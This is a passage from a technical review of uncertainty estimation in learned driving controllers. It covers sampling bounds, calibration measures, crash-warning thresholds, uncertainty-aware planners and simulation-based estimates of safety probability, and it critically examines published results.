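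Entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio also ignore how far apart the classes are. Their values in the second row would be the same if "left" and "right" were neighbouring steering classes with almost the same effect on the car's path. Variance and $\eta_2$ take distance into account. If half the networks choose one steering class and half choose the next, the variation ratio is 0.5, but $\eta_2$ is 1 with an $\epsilon$ of one class width. Variance, however, ignores the shape of the distribution. An even split between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right has a variance of 100, and so does a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Wintel and colleagues found speed predictions with more than one peak in their planner and suggest that entropy might capture them better. They add that variance alone can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

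Mutual information can be no larger than the logarithm of the number of classes, about 3.0 nats for 20 classes and 5.3 for 200, so a threshold chosen for one controller may not suit another with a different number of classes.

### How many networks to draw

The exact value of $\eta_2$ would require every network in the posterior. In practice one draws $n$ networks, records a one for each command within $\epsilon$ of the chosen command and a zero for each command outside it, and uses the share of ones, $\hat\eta_2$, as the estimate. Michelmore and colleagues choose the number of draws so that

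$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac2\gamma,$$

which ensures that the estimate differs from the true value by more than the error margin $\theta$ with probability at most $\gamma$.

They credit the bound to Herman Chernoff's work of 1952, though this version usually goes by the name of Wassily Hoeffding. For any $s>0$, the estimate exceeds the true value by at least $\theta$ exactly when $e^{sn(\hat\eta_2-\eta_2)}$ is at least $e^{sn\theta}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most the expected value of the first expression divided by the second. Since the draws are independent, the expected value is a product of $n$ factors, one per draw, and Hoeffding showed that each is at most $e^{s^2/8}$ when the draws lie between 0 and 1. Therefore

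$$P(\hat\eta_2-\eta_2\ge\theta)\le e^{-sn\theta+ns^2/8}.$$

The right side is smallest at $s=4\theta$, where it equals $e^{-2n\theta^2}$. The same bound holds for underestimates, so the total probability is at most $2e^{-2n\theta^2}$. Requiring this to be below $\gamma$ gives the formula for $n$.

For $\theta=\gamma=0.05$, the formula asks for 738 draws per frame. The 2018 controller made 128 passes, for which the margin is

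$$\theta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2\times128}}\approx0.12.$$

The 2019 warning system used levels of 0.6 and 0.7 for $\eta_2$. With 128 draws, an estimate of 0.65 is compatible with true values from 0.53 to 0.77, so we can't tell whether the true value is above or below either level. The bound that gives this range is conservative because it must hold for every possible value of $\eta_2$. If the true value is 0.65, about 95% of estimates from 128 draws fall within 0.08 of it, a range that still includes both levels.

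Michelmore and colleagues note that sequential methods, which stop once the answer is clear enough, might need fewer samples. With a fixed number, however, one knows the sample count in advance and can run all the draws in parallel. In their 2019 networks only the last layers were random, so 738 draws would have required 738 passes through those layers but just one through the rest. Some methods with a Bayesian last layer avoid sampling entirely. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes one that computes the predictive distribution by formula in a single pass. This removes the sampling error, but the method still has the limits of fixed early layers.

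Very small samples also affect estimates of mutual information. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) estimates it from five dropout passes, though only during training, where the estimate contributes to the reward. If 60% of the networks are certain of left and the rest are certain of right, the true mutual information is 0.673. Estimates from five draws average 0.56, and about 9% of the time all five networks agree, so the estimate is zero.

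The bound requires independent draws. Fresh dropout masks and fresh samples from a variational approximation are independent, but HMC generates each sample from the previous one. Hoffmann and Klein (2023), in *Marginally Calibrated Response Distributions for End-to-End Learning in Autonomous Driving*, saw obvious correlation between successive samples in some of their HMC chains for a steering network. If neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9 that decays geometrically with distance, 738 of them carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. The bound also assumes that the command was fixed before the draws. If the same draws choose the command by a vote, the estimate is biased upwards. For example, if the true split between two commands is even, the winner of 128 votes has an average share of about 0.535 rather than 0.5.

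The guarantee applies to one frame at a time. A minute of driving at ten frames a second has 600 frames, and with $\gamma=0.05$ the bound allows an average of 30 estimates to fall outside the margin. Dividing $\gamma$ by 600 keeps all 600 estimates inside the margin with at least 95% probability, but raises the requirement to 2,018 draws per frame.

Sampling more networks brings the estimate closer to its value under the approximate posterior. It doesn't correct the approximation or check whether the command keeps the car in its lane, so the sampled networks can still produce similar commands that steer the car out of it.

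### Comparing predictions with what happened

Probabilities are calibrated if they match observed frequencies. If a steering network gives intervals that should contain the driver's angle 90% of the time, one can check their calibration by measuring coverage, the share of held-out frames in which the angle falls inside the interval. One can test decision confidence similarly by collecting the frames with $\eta_2$ near 0.7 and counting how often the chosen command was close to the driver's. The result need not be near 70%, because $\eta_2$ is defined without reference to the driver's command.

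A common summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts $N$ predictions into groups by their stated probability and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{observed frequency}_b-\text{stated probability}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in group $b$. Large groups count the most, so if nearly all frames show an empty straight road, the total can be low even when the probabilities at obstacles are badly wrong.

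Calibration also doesn't guarantee that a prediction is informative. A predictor could ignore the camera image and always return the overall distribution of steering angles. Its 90% interval would contain 90% of the angles in similar data, but it would be equally wide on a straight road and in a bend. Researchers therefore also check how narrow the intervals are (sharpness) and whether errors are larger when the stated uncertainty is high.

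### Steering angles on Californian highways

Hoffmann and Klein tested calibration, coverage and the relation between error and predicted variance on comma2k19, a dataset of over 33 hours of video recorded on Californian highways. They took a fifth of it, removed lane changes and erratic driving by hand, and split the remainder into 43,736 images for training and 10,472 for validation. Their network was a version of PilotNet with ten features in its last hidden layer.

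Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the overall distribution of steering angles in the training data, with density $p_Y$ and cumulative distribution $F_Y$.
2. Convert every angle $y$ into $z=\Phi^{-1}(F_Y(y))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The converted values then follow a bell curve.
3. Train PilotNet to predict $z$, and fit a Bayesian linear model to its ten features.
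4. For a new image $o$, take the mean $\hat m$ and standard deviation $\hat s$ that this model predicts for $z$, and convert the result back into a density over angles:

$$\hat p(y\mid o)=p_Y(y)\,\frac{\phi\big((z-\hat m)/\hat s\big)}{\hat s\,\phi(z)},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density. The formula takes the overall distribution of angles and reweights it according to the image. The result can be skewed or have several peaks, and it needs only one pass through the network.

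By construction, these densities are marginally calibrated on the training data, meaning that their average over all images equals the overall distribution of steering angles. The method does not guarantee probabilistic calibration, which requires that 10% of the angles fall below the predicted 10% point, 20% below the 20% point, and so on.

Hoffmann and Klein tried two priors for the linear model. The ridge prior shrinks all weights in the same way, while the horseshoe prior shrinks each weight by its own amount. They compared both versions to dropout with 1,000 masks per image and to a mixture density network, which outputs a weighted sum of 50 Gaussians. The table gives results on the validation images, with both versions of their method fitted by variational inference.

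| Model | Mean absolute error | Within 0.5° of the driver | Coverage of intervals | Larger errors at higher variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 2.16° | 33.1% | | |
| Ordinary PilotNet | 1.42° | 29.3% | | |
| Dropout | 1.41° | 29.4% | Unreliable | Hardly |
| Mixture density network | 1.36° | 30.4% | Accurate | Clearly |
| Copula model, ridge | 1.34° | 32.2% | Most accurate | Hardly |
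| Copula model, horseshoe | 1.29° | 33.5% | Accurate | Partly |

Hoffmann and Klein's copula model matched the overall distribution of steering angles better than dropout and the mixture density network did, although no method had perfect probabilistic calibration. The ridge version of the copula model had the most accurate intervals, but its variance was almost useless for identifying frames with large errors. The mixture density network identified those frames best, so it would probably be a better choice than the ridge version for a warning system, which has to find the few bad frames among thousands of good ones.

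By the sampling bound at $\gamma=0.05$, 1,000 independent draws estimate the probability of a given interval to within 0.043. It is therefore doubtful that using "only" 1,000 masks, the explanation Hoffmann and Klein give, fully accounts for dropout's unreliable intervals. Any larger gap would have to come from another source, such as dropout's poor approximation of the posterior.

Highway driving is also an easy test of calibration. A model that always steers straight came within half a degree of the driver's steering angle more often than dropout did, so the averages in this study mostly reflect straight road. On a training image where the road divided, the copula models gave some probability to both branches, while dropout and the mixture density network produced almost a single peak. On an image with an unfamiliar lane pattern, all the methods showed high uncertainty. Each of these results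 comes from a single image. Hoffmann and Klein warn that their method isn't designed for data unlike the training set, because the overall distribution of training angles influences every prediction.

### Calibration of trajectories and risk since 2025

In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of network to classify the track ahead of a small autonomous race car, from straight to a hard left or right turn. The network they recommend, which can assign belief to sets of classes, was 75.5% accurate, compared with 67.9% for an ordinary network and 56.5% for a Bayesian one. They say it is also better calibrated because its entropy was clearly higher on images of fallen or randomly placed cones. Higher entropy on such images helps detect confusing scenes, but it isn't a test of calibration, which would check whether, for example,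 predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

*CoSel* (2026) compares predicted collision risks with observed collision frequencies for an end-to-end driving system that can also receive data from roadside sensors and other vehicles. The test used 5,962 simulated frames. For each frame, the test extended 15 trajectories at constant speed and checked whether they would hit any of the recorded road users. With the car's own detections and those of the roadside sensors, a predicted risk of 0.35 corresponded to an observed frequency of 0.24, and a predicted risk of 0.75 to 0.57, so the system overestimated risk in this range. It underestimated risk at the bottom of the scale. When it had only the car's own detections, 7.1% of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero hit something, and roadside detections reduced this to 2.9%. The expected calibration error was between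 0.073 and 0.079 with or without the extra data, so it does not reflect the improvement at the bottom of the scale, where calibration matters most for safety.

One remedy is to learn a correction from held-out data. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) predicts the chance that an image-controlled system will still be safe some steps later. Its uncorrected predictors were typically overconfident when they predicted a chance above 0.5. For a simulated racing car, the best correction was isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from predicted to observed probability. Learned corrections reduced calibration error even for long prediction horizons.

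Better calibration can change how a vehicle moves. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) connected predictions of pedestrian movement to a planner and found that well-calibrated predictions led to safer paths. These paths were moderately longer because the planner made more detours or waited for people to pass. Small improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference.

Conformal prediction instead puts a region of guaranteed coverage around the output of any predictor. The split version runs the predictor on held-out cases and sorts its errors by size. With 99 errors, the 90th smallest becomes the radius, and a new prediction will be within that distance of the truth with at least 90% probability. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution, but the new case has to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information.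 *ELLIPSE* (2026) used artificially varied data to calibrate regions around predicted waypoints to a 90% coverage target, and reached between 88% and 95% coverage on an adversarial test set.

Coverage at each position doesn't imply coverage of a whole path. If each of eight positions has a 5% chance of lying outside its region, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 40%. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) avoids adding up these chances by calibrating a single score for each path, its largest weighted error at any step. Consecutive frames of a drive also resemble one another, so they are not independent evidence. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore calibrates on whole driving sessions instead of individual planning windows.

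The guarantee weakens when the test cases involve a different kind of driving from the calibration cases. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested vehicle trajectories from nuScenes, a dataset recorded on real roads. Average coverage reached the 90% target when the calibration and test cases came from the same mix of driving. When the paper calibrated on straight driving and tested on turns, the 90th-percentile error rose from 20.2 to 29.7 metres, so a region with a radius of 20.2 metres would miss the vehicle's final position in more than 10% of turns.

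## Using uncertainty to predict and prevent crashes

An uncertainty score affects a drive only when a program compares it with a threshold and acts on the result. To choose the threshold, engineers let the controller drive many times, usually in a simulator, and record the score for every frame and what happened next. They look for a value that most scores exceed before a crash and few exceed in normal driving. Then they decide what the car should do when the score exceeds the threshold, such as slow down, alert the driver or brake.

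Scores before crashes overlap with scores in normal driving, so every threshold misses some dangerous frames and flags some harmless ones. The true positive rate is the share of dangerous frames that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless frames that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The AUC, the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second, is a common summary over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous frame has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a badly calibrated score can still make a good alarm.

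### Predicting crashes in the Udacity simulator

In 2018, Michelmore and colleagues tested whether dropout uncertainty rises before a car crashes. They trained two versions of PilotNet on 24,496 images using Udacity's driving simulator, in which the car drove at about 15 mph. The version that output a single steering angle crashed about twice per lap, while the version that chose among 200 steering classes averaged between zero and one crash per lap.

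The team started with 200 single images picked at random from the test set. On each image, they drew a line from the car in the direction of the predicted angle, about as long as three seconds of travel, and labelled the image unsafe if the line ended off the road. Mutual information from the classification network separated unsafe from safe images with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the variance of the regression network. At a threshold of 0.612, mutual information flagged 81% of the unsafe images and 28% of the safe ones. The labels are approximate, because in a sharp bend a straight line can leave the road even when the steering is right.

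They then let the car drive until it crashed, and compared the scores from up to six seconds before each crash with scores from the same interval before a moment of normal driving. Mutual information was most informative about three seconds ahead, where a threshold of 0.501 flagged 73% of the crashes and 28% of the normal cases. The team chose the threshold using the same data, so these rates would probably be somewhat worse on new drives.

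In the first five crashes, the score first crossed the threshold 3.5 to 7.5 seconds before impact, and its clearest peak came 1.2 to 5.2 seconds before. But if 28% of normal frames are above the threshold, some of the earliest crossings may have been unrelated to the crash. At the simulator's six frames per second, that rate amounts to about 100 flagged frames per minute of uneventful driving.

### Why most alarms would be false

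Crashes are rare, which makes a false positive rate of 28% worse than it sounds. Suppose that one window of driving in 1,000 comes just before a crash. Of 100,000 windows, 100 precede a crash, and 73 of these set off the alarm. So do 28% of the other 99,900, which is 27,972 windows. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{73}{73+27{,}972}\approx0.26\%,$$

or about one in 384. If only one window in a million precedes a crash, it is about one in 384,000. For half the alarms to be right at the original crash rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.07%.

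The value of such an alarm depends on how the car responds. If every correct alarm prevents a crash, the system is worthwhile as long as a crash is more than 383 times as harmful as a needless response. Briefly reducing speed could well meet that condition, although doing so in 28% of normal windows would make the car slow overall. Asking the driver to take over probably wouldn't meet it, since a driver who gets hundreds of false requests for each real one will soon start ignoring them.

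If windows were independent, requiring three alarms in a row would cut the false positive rate from 28% to 2.2%, but also the true positive rate from 73% to 39%. Neighbouring windows show nearly the same scene, so the real reduction in false alarms would be smaller. Waiting also uses up some of the three seconds.

### Warning levels and the obstacle test in CARLA

For their 2019 controllers, Michelmore and colleagues matched the strength of the response to the strength of the warning. Their system uses decision confidence, $\eta_2$, together with mutual information:

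| Decision confidence | Mutual information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | Up to 0.45 | None |
| At least 0.7 | Above 0.45 | Slow down |
| From 0.6 to just under 0.7 | Any | Slow down and alert the operator |
| Below 0.6 | Any | Brake and tell the operator to take over |

The limit on mutual information gives an earlier warning than $\eta_2$ alone. If each sampled network assigns all its probability to one of two commands that are far apart, mutual information exceeds 0.45 nats once fewer than about 83% of the networks predict the chosen command. The warning comes even sooner if the remaining networks are spread over more steering classes. With 90% predicting the chosen command and the rest divided equally among five other classes, mutual information is already 0.49 nats.

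The test placed the car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle on a single road. The team first let the controllers drive without any warning system. Uncertainty spiked as the car neared the obstacle, and the team used these spikes to set the thresholds.

When the network was fitted by variational inference, the estimated safety probability in unfamiliar conditions was 0.00 without the warning system and 0.90 with it, each with an error margin of 0.05. In familiar conditions it was 1.00 with the system on, and the operator was never prompted to take over. The paper doesn't specify how the unfamiliar conditions differed from the familiar ones.

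A car that brakes before the obstacle and stays there is in the safe set at every step up to the horizon, so stopping counts as a success. The rise to 0.90 therefore shows that the system responded in time in about nine runs out of ten, but not that the car learned to get past the obstacle. A system that braked at the start of every run would have scored 1.00, but the result in familiar conditions shows that this system doesn't stop everywhere.

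These two results don't measure how often the car would stop in unfamiliar conditions with nothing in the way, such as in a kind of weather missing from the training data. The test also used one stationary obstacle, and the team tuned the thresholds on runs past it, so a fair estimate would need new runs and other obstacles.

Low confidence can also make the system brake when the car is in no danger, such as when half the sampled networks steer left around an obstacle and half steer right. Michelmore and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and autonomy, because stricter thresholds trigger requests for help more often.

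### Dropout and ensembles on 265 failures

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports the largest of the three tests. It used the Udacity simulator at 30 mph and the same basic steering network, trained on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving. The 265 failures, in which the car left the track, occurred in severe conditions such as snow at night, in milder rain, fog and snow, and in sunshine with deliberately faulty networks.

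Grewal and colleagues set their thresholds without using any crashes. They recorded the uncertainty during normal driving, kept the highest score in each window, and fitted a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to those scores. The threshold is the score below which a chosen share of normal windows should fall. With one-second windows and a share of 99.9%, a false alarm should occur about every 17 minutes. The method is useful to developers who can't crash cars to collect data. But the highest share they tried, 99.999%, corresponds to one false alarm in 28 hours, and they had only one normal run for each of the three sources of failures. A threshold that high depends on the Gamma curve being accurate far beyond the recorded scores.

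Dropout and deep ensembles were compared with two older detectors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle uses a separate network that compresses each camera image to a few numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data. ThirdEye, unlike SelfOracle, uses the internals of the driving network. It computes attention maps, which show the parts of the image that influenced the steering, and turns them into a score.

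The main measure was the $F_3$ score, which combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that were right, with recall $R$, the share of failures detected:

$$F_3=\frac{10PR}{9P+R}.$$

The $F_3$ score strongly favours recall. A detector scores 0.91 if it catches every failure but half its alarms are false, and 0.53 if it gives no false alarms but misses half the failures. The table gives averages over the three sources of failures, with $F_3$ in percent. All columns except the last two also average over warning times of one, two and three seconds.

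| Method | Precision | Recall | $F_3$ | $F_3$ at three seconds | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 32 passes | 37% | 92% | 76 | 69 | 13.6 ms |
| Dropout, 128 passes | 36% | 88% | 74 | 67 | 46.9 ms |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90 | 80 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94 | 84 | 17.7 ms |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 | 61 | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 | 62 | About 105 times an ensemble's |

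Five networks were enough to beat dropout on every measure. They were also faster because the computer could run all five at once on its 16 processor threads. More dropout passes didn't help, so the false alarms more likely came from the dropout approximation than from sampling error.

The results varied a lot with the kind of failure. In severe weather, the ensemble of five caught every failure even three seconds ahead, but only about 42% of its alarms were correct. The paper's abstract says ensembles detect most failures "without any false alarms", which is true of the ensemble of 50 in severe weather but not of the smaller ones. In milder weather, the ensemble of five caught every failure one second ahead but only 70% three seconds ahead. Perhaps light rain or fog differs too little from normal conditions to raise the networks' uncertainty until the car is already driving badly.

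SelfOracle did better than dropout with 32 passes in severe weather, with an $F_3$ of 92 against 71. On the faulty networks it scored only 57, against 90 for dropout. This makes sense because a camera image of a sunny road looks familiar even if the network steering the car is badly trained. The two methods may therefore catch different failures. Grewal and colleagues don't expect a combination to beat ensembles, but they base this on its need for more computation rather than on how many failures it would catch.

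They warn that their results may not carry over to other driving systems, uncertainty methods or simulators, because they tested few driving systems, two uncertainty methods and one simulator. They also changed how they calculated the detection windows, so the scores for SelfOracle and ThirdEye differ from those in earlier publications.

The failures came from existing simulation recordings, but the team trained new networks to compute the dropout and ensemble scores. The scores therefore seem to measure one network's uncertainty about images that another network's steering produced. No alarm changed the course of a drive, so the study tests prediction but not how many crashes a response would have prevented. The paper is also inconsistent about false alarms. According to its methods section, they were counted in normal runs, but its results section attributes the low precision to measurement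 in abnormal conditions. The precision figures are therefore a poor guide to how often the alarms would interrupt an ordinary trip.

### Confident errors, late warnings and unsafe stops

Disagreement among sampled networks can't reveal a mistake that they all share. Lowering the threshold helps only if the score rises at least a little before the crash. In the 2018 study, 27% of crashes stayed below the threshold three seconds ahead, and in the 2019 obstacle test about one run in ten still ended in a collision. In some of these cases the warning may have come too late, but others could be confident errors. A detector that examines the images separately, such as SelfOracle, can catch some of these errors because it doesn't rely on disagreement among the steering networks. It also misses some kinds of failure, as its results on faulty networks show.

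A warning also has to come early enough for the response. Suppose a stationary obstacle is three seconds ahead and the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At speed $v$, the obstacle is $3v$ metres away and stopping takes $v^2/10$ metres, so a car that brakes at once can stop in time from up to 30 metres per second, or 67 mph. If it instead waits for a driver who needs two seconds to react, the limit is

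$$v=2\times5\times(3-2)=10\text{ metres per second},$$

or 22 mph. On a wet road with half the grip, both limits halve. Steering back into the lane can take less room than stopping, so some failures would leave more time than this.

The three-second warning may be shorter at higher speeds. At 15 mph, the car in the 2018 study covered about 20 metres in three seconds. If uncertainty rises 20 metres from a hazard because that is where the camera shows it clearly, a car at 60 mph would get only 0.75 seconds of warning. Michelmore and colleagues suggested that three seconds could be enough for an appropriate response, and planned to vary the car's speed in later work. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work in the same simulator in which three seconds was enough at 30 mph.

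Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that brakes sharply in traffic can be hit from behind, and one that stops on a railway crossing or just past a blind bend is in more danger than if it had kept going. Slowing down first, as the system does at its milder warning levels, reduces the risk of a rear-end collision. The only other vehicle described in the CARLA obstacle test is the one in front of the car, so the test couldn't count such a collision against the warning system. The results would at least show unsafe stops if the safe set also required enough distance to vehicles behind.

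### Switching to a model-based controller

The car could also hand control to another program. In *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) switch from a Bayesian steering network to the model predictive controller whose steering it learned to imitate. The controller uses equations of the car's motion to plan a short stretch ahead, carries out the first command and then plans again. It needs more computing power than the network, so the aim is to use it only when the network is too uncertain.

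Lee and colleagues find the switching threshold automatically. Their program draws candidate thresholds from a bell curve, tests each in a simulated drive in which something unexpected happens, and fits a new bell curve to the best ones. After several rounds, the curve narrows around a good value. Each drive scores one point for every step under the network's control, plus $T$ points if it succeeds, where $T$ is the maximum number of steps. Without the points for using the network, the best strategy would always be to hand over control immediately.

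If $T$ is 100 and an obstacle appears at the start, switching at once and avoiding it earns 100 points, while switching after 30 steps and avoiding it earns 130. Staying with the network and crashing after 60 steps earns 60. The reward is therefore highest for the latest switch that still avoids the obstacle, which leaves little room for a slippery road or a slow response. A developer who wanted a safety margin would have to reward earlier switches.

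In a simulation of a one-fifth-scale car driving at 5 metres per second, the method learned to switch in time to avoid an obstacle that was not in the network's training data. The team says that uncertainty in this simulator rose "far later than would be ideal", and suggests using models that predict how uncertainty will develop. In another task, balancing a pole on a cart using a camera, the network's uncertainty grew with the size of an unfamiliar object and was extremely sensitive to its colour, so a small obstacle in certain colours might not trigger the switch.

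This approach also assumes that the backup can handle the situations that make the network uncertain. The model predictive controller had access to the full state of the simulated system, whereas the steering network had only camera images. On a real road, the backup would need other sensors to detect the obstacle, and fog or glare could affect those too.

### Uncertainty in the planners of 2025 and 2026

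All these systems don't alter the planned path until an alarm goes off. Several recent end-to-end planners instead use uncertainty to choose the path. Two of them, SUPER-AD and Mimir, both from late 2025, were developed on NAVSIM, a benchmark built mainly from recordings of real traffic. A planner proposes a path for the next few seconds, and the benchmark checks it for faults such as collisions or driving off the road. The surrounding vehicles follow the recording and don't react to the planned path.

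Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, estimate uncertainty about where the car can drive. Their network turns camera images into a map of the surroundings seen from above. For each point, it predicts scores for classes such as road and sidewalk, along with how noisy these scores are. Sampling from the noise gives an average probability $\bar p$ that the point is drivable. Let $H$ be the entropy of this probability in bits, which is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 at even odds. The safety score of the point is

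$$S=\bar p\,(1-H)+0.5H.$$

A point that is 90% likely to be drivable has $H=0.47$ and $S=0.71$, so the formula pulls the scores of uncertain points towards one half. Each candidate path gets the lowest score along it. The planner gives priority to paths with higher scores and discards any path that crosses a non-drivable area.

Adding uncertainty to the planner raised its overall driving score slightly, from 67.8 to 69.7 out of 100, on a difficult subset of the benchmark. Ryu and colleagues model only aleatoric uncertainty and leave epistemic uncertainty for future work, so the map can still show low uncertainty where it is wrong about a type of road the network has never seen.

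Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Mimir*, apply uncertainty to a goal point, the position that the car should reach in four seconds. One part of the system selects the goal, and another plans a path towards it. If the goal is wrong, the path usually is too. Mimir therefore predicts a spread $b$ for each coordinate and uses it to set how strongly the goal influences the path. For a true coordinate $v$ and a predicted one $\mu$, training minimizes

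$$\log(2b)+\frac{|v-\mu|}{b},$$

which is smallest when $b$ equals the error $|v-\mu|$. The network thus learns how wrong its goals tend to be in scenes like those in the training data. Nothing in this formula forces $b$ to grow in an unfamiliar scene.

The test set was Navhard, which has 450 real frames and 5,462 synthetic ones. Adding the spread raised the driving score from 31.1 to 33.3, and also changing how the system updates its goals raised it to 34.6. An earlier planner, DiffusionDrive, scored 28.9. However, the version that scored 33.3 was slightly worse than DiffusionDrive at avoiding at-fault collisions, so most of its advantage came from other things, such as staying on the road. Xing and colleagues object to ensembles because they require training and deploying several models.

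Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMind*, keep several explanations of the scene at once. A model that handles both images and language writes them as sentences, for example that a cyclist is about to cross or that the cyclist will wait. About twice a second, it updates each explanation and rates how well it fits the new images. With a rating $s$ between 0 and 1, the new weight of an explanation is proportional to

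$$w_{\text{old}}\,e^{s/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ makes the weights react more strongly. With $\beta=0.25$, two equally weighted explanations with ratings of 0.9 and 0.4 move to 88% and 12%. A faster controller plans the path about ten times a second from a weighted mix of all the explanations. In one intersection scene, the system began with four equal explanations and ended with a weight of 0.78 on slowing down and 0.22 on stopping.

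DriveMind was tested on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, where the controller's own commands determine what it sees next. Keeping several explanations raised the share of completed routes from 41% to 54% and the driving score from 68.5 to 81.4. The largest gains came at intersections without traffic lights and in encounters with oncoming traffic. The benchmark's efficiency score fell from 135 to 115, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious driving. The comparison system also kept no memory between steps, so memory could explain part of the gain.

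Shi and colleagues note that the weights express relative support and aren't calibrated probabilities. The same model writes the explanations and rates them, so it can give a high weight to its own mistake. DriveMind was also evaluated on NAVSIM, where its score rose from 78.2 to 81.0. None of the tests reported for SUPER-AD, Mimir or DriveMind used a real car.

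## Estimating the probability of a safe drive by simulation

The two results of the obstacle test, 0.00 without the warning system and 0.90 with it, are estimates of the finite-horizon safety probability, $\eta_1$. Michelmore and colleagues define it as

$$\eta_1=P\big(\omega(k)\in X\ \text{for every}\ k\in[0,T]\ \big|\ \pi\big),$$

where $\omega(k)$ is the state at step $k$ of a run, $X$ is the safe set, $T$ is the horizon and $\pi$ is the policy. A controller is $\delta$-safe if $\eta_1$ is at least $\delta$. A run that leaves the safe set at a single step counts as a failure, even if the car is back in its lane a moment later. A longer horizon can only lower $\eta_1$, because each extra step is another chance to fail.

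A driving simulator provides no formula for $\eta_1$, but it can produce as many runs as computing time allows. Each run either stays safe or doesn't, so one can estimate $\eta_1$ like the bias of a coin. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the general method, statistical model checking, as sampling many random runs from an executable model and computing a confidence interval from the results. Unlike methods that go through every state of a system, it needs very little memory, and the required number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the simulator.

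### From a definition to a number of runs

A test has five steps:

1. Fix the controller, including the rule that turns sampled networks into one command and any warning system.
2. Fix the safe set, the horizon and the scenario distribution, from which the simulator draws weather, traffic and starting positions.
3. Choose an error margin $\theta$ and a miss probability $\gamma$, and compute the number of runs from $n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac2\gamma$.
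4. For each run, draw a new scenario independently of the others and simulate until the car leaves the safe set or reaches the horizon.
5. Divide the number of safe runs by $n$ to get the estimate $\hat\eta_1$, and report $\hat\eta_1-\theta$ as the safety probability that the evidence supports.

The third step uses the same bound that gave the number of sampled networks for decision confidence, but each sample is now a whole drive. With $\gamma=0.05$, a margin of 0.05 requires 738 runs and a margin of 0.01 requires 18,445. Simulating one-minute drives in real time would take about 12 hours for the smaller test and almost 13 days for the larger one.

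An estimate of 0.91 with a margin of 0.05 supports the claim that $\eta_1$ is at least 0.86. The 95% confidence level means that if many teams ran this test, at most one in 20 would get an interval that misses the true value. Someone who needs only the lower bound can replace $\ln(2/\gamma)$ with $\ln(1/\gamma)$, which reduces the number of runs from 738 to 600.

The runs must be independent of each other, though frames within a run can be dependent. At ten frames a second, 738 one-minute runs contain 442,800 frames but count as only 738 samples, because each frame depends on the ones before it. Independence also requires something in the simulation to vary. The Oxford controllers are deterministic, so if the weather, traffic, starting position and camera noise were all fixed, the simulator would produce the same drive 738 times.

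### The roundabout test

The 2019 study applies this method in most detail to a right turn at a roundabout in CARLA. The team placed the car about 10 metres from the entrance and recorded the simulator's autopilot taking the first exit. They drew two boundary lines along the route and counted a run as safe if the car stayed between them. The test included weather other than the clear noon of the training data.

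| Method | Estimated $\eta_1$, all weathers | Supported by the test | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.766 | 0.716 | Paths varied widely and often crossed a boundary |
| Variational inference | 0.91 | 0.86 | The car veered into the centre lane of the roundabout |
| Dropout | 0.58 | 0.53 | The controller failed in the rain |

Dropout was the only method with a perfect score in the training weather, and it did slightly better than HMC in the dimmer afternoon light. Its overall estimate was 0.87 without rain and 0.58 with rain included. Even if dropout failed every rainy run, a drop that large means at least about a third of the runs were rainy, so the 0.58 depends heavily on how often it rained in the test.

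The intervals for the three methods don't overlap, so the differences between these controllers are probably real. It is less clear that the methods themselves differ, because the results cover one trained controller per method and another round of training might have given a different order. Michelmore and colleagues attribute HMC's failures to its wide variance. But the car followed the most likely steering class, so disagreement among the sampled networks couldn't affect its steering directly. A wide posterior may instead have flattened the average probabilities, so that small changes in the image could switch the most likely class.

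The preprint by Michelmore and colleagues, posted in a single version in September 2019, gives the margin of 0.05 but not the number of runs, $\gamma$ or the horizon. It refers readers to the code for the full training settings, but the group's web page for the conference version, Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2020), does not link to any code. Under the formula, a margin of 0.05 requires 600 runs for $\gamma=0.1$, 738 for $\gamma=0.05$ and 1,060 for $\gamma=0.01$. Anyone repeating the test would have to choose $\gamma$ and guess how long the car must stay between the lines.

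### Tighter intervals from the same runs

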